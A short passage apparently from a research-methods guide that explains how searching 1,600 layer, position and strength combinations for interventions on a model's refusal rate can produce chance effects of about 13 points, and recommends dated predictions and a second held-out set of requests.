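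#### A result chosen after seeing the large model

With 80 layers, five token positions and four strengths, a researcher can try 1,600 combinations. Suppose interventions unrelated to refusal shift the refusal rate by about 4 percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation). If the attempts were independent, the best of the 1,600 would show an effect of about 13 points by chance. Real attempts overlap, so the figure would be somewhat lower, but a researcher could still mistake it for a real effect.

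If the write-up includes a layer, strength or exclusion that is not in the dated predictions, this suggests that the researcher chose it after seeing the results. Such choices are fine if the researcher labels the result as exploratory and tests it on the second set of requests, where a chance effect will usually shrink or disappear.
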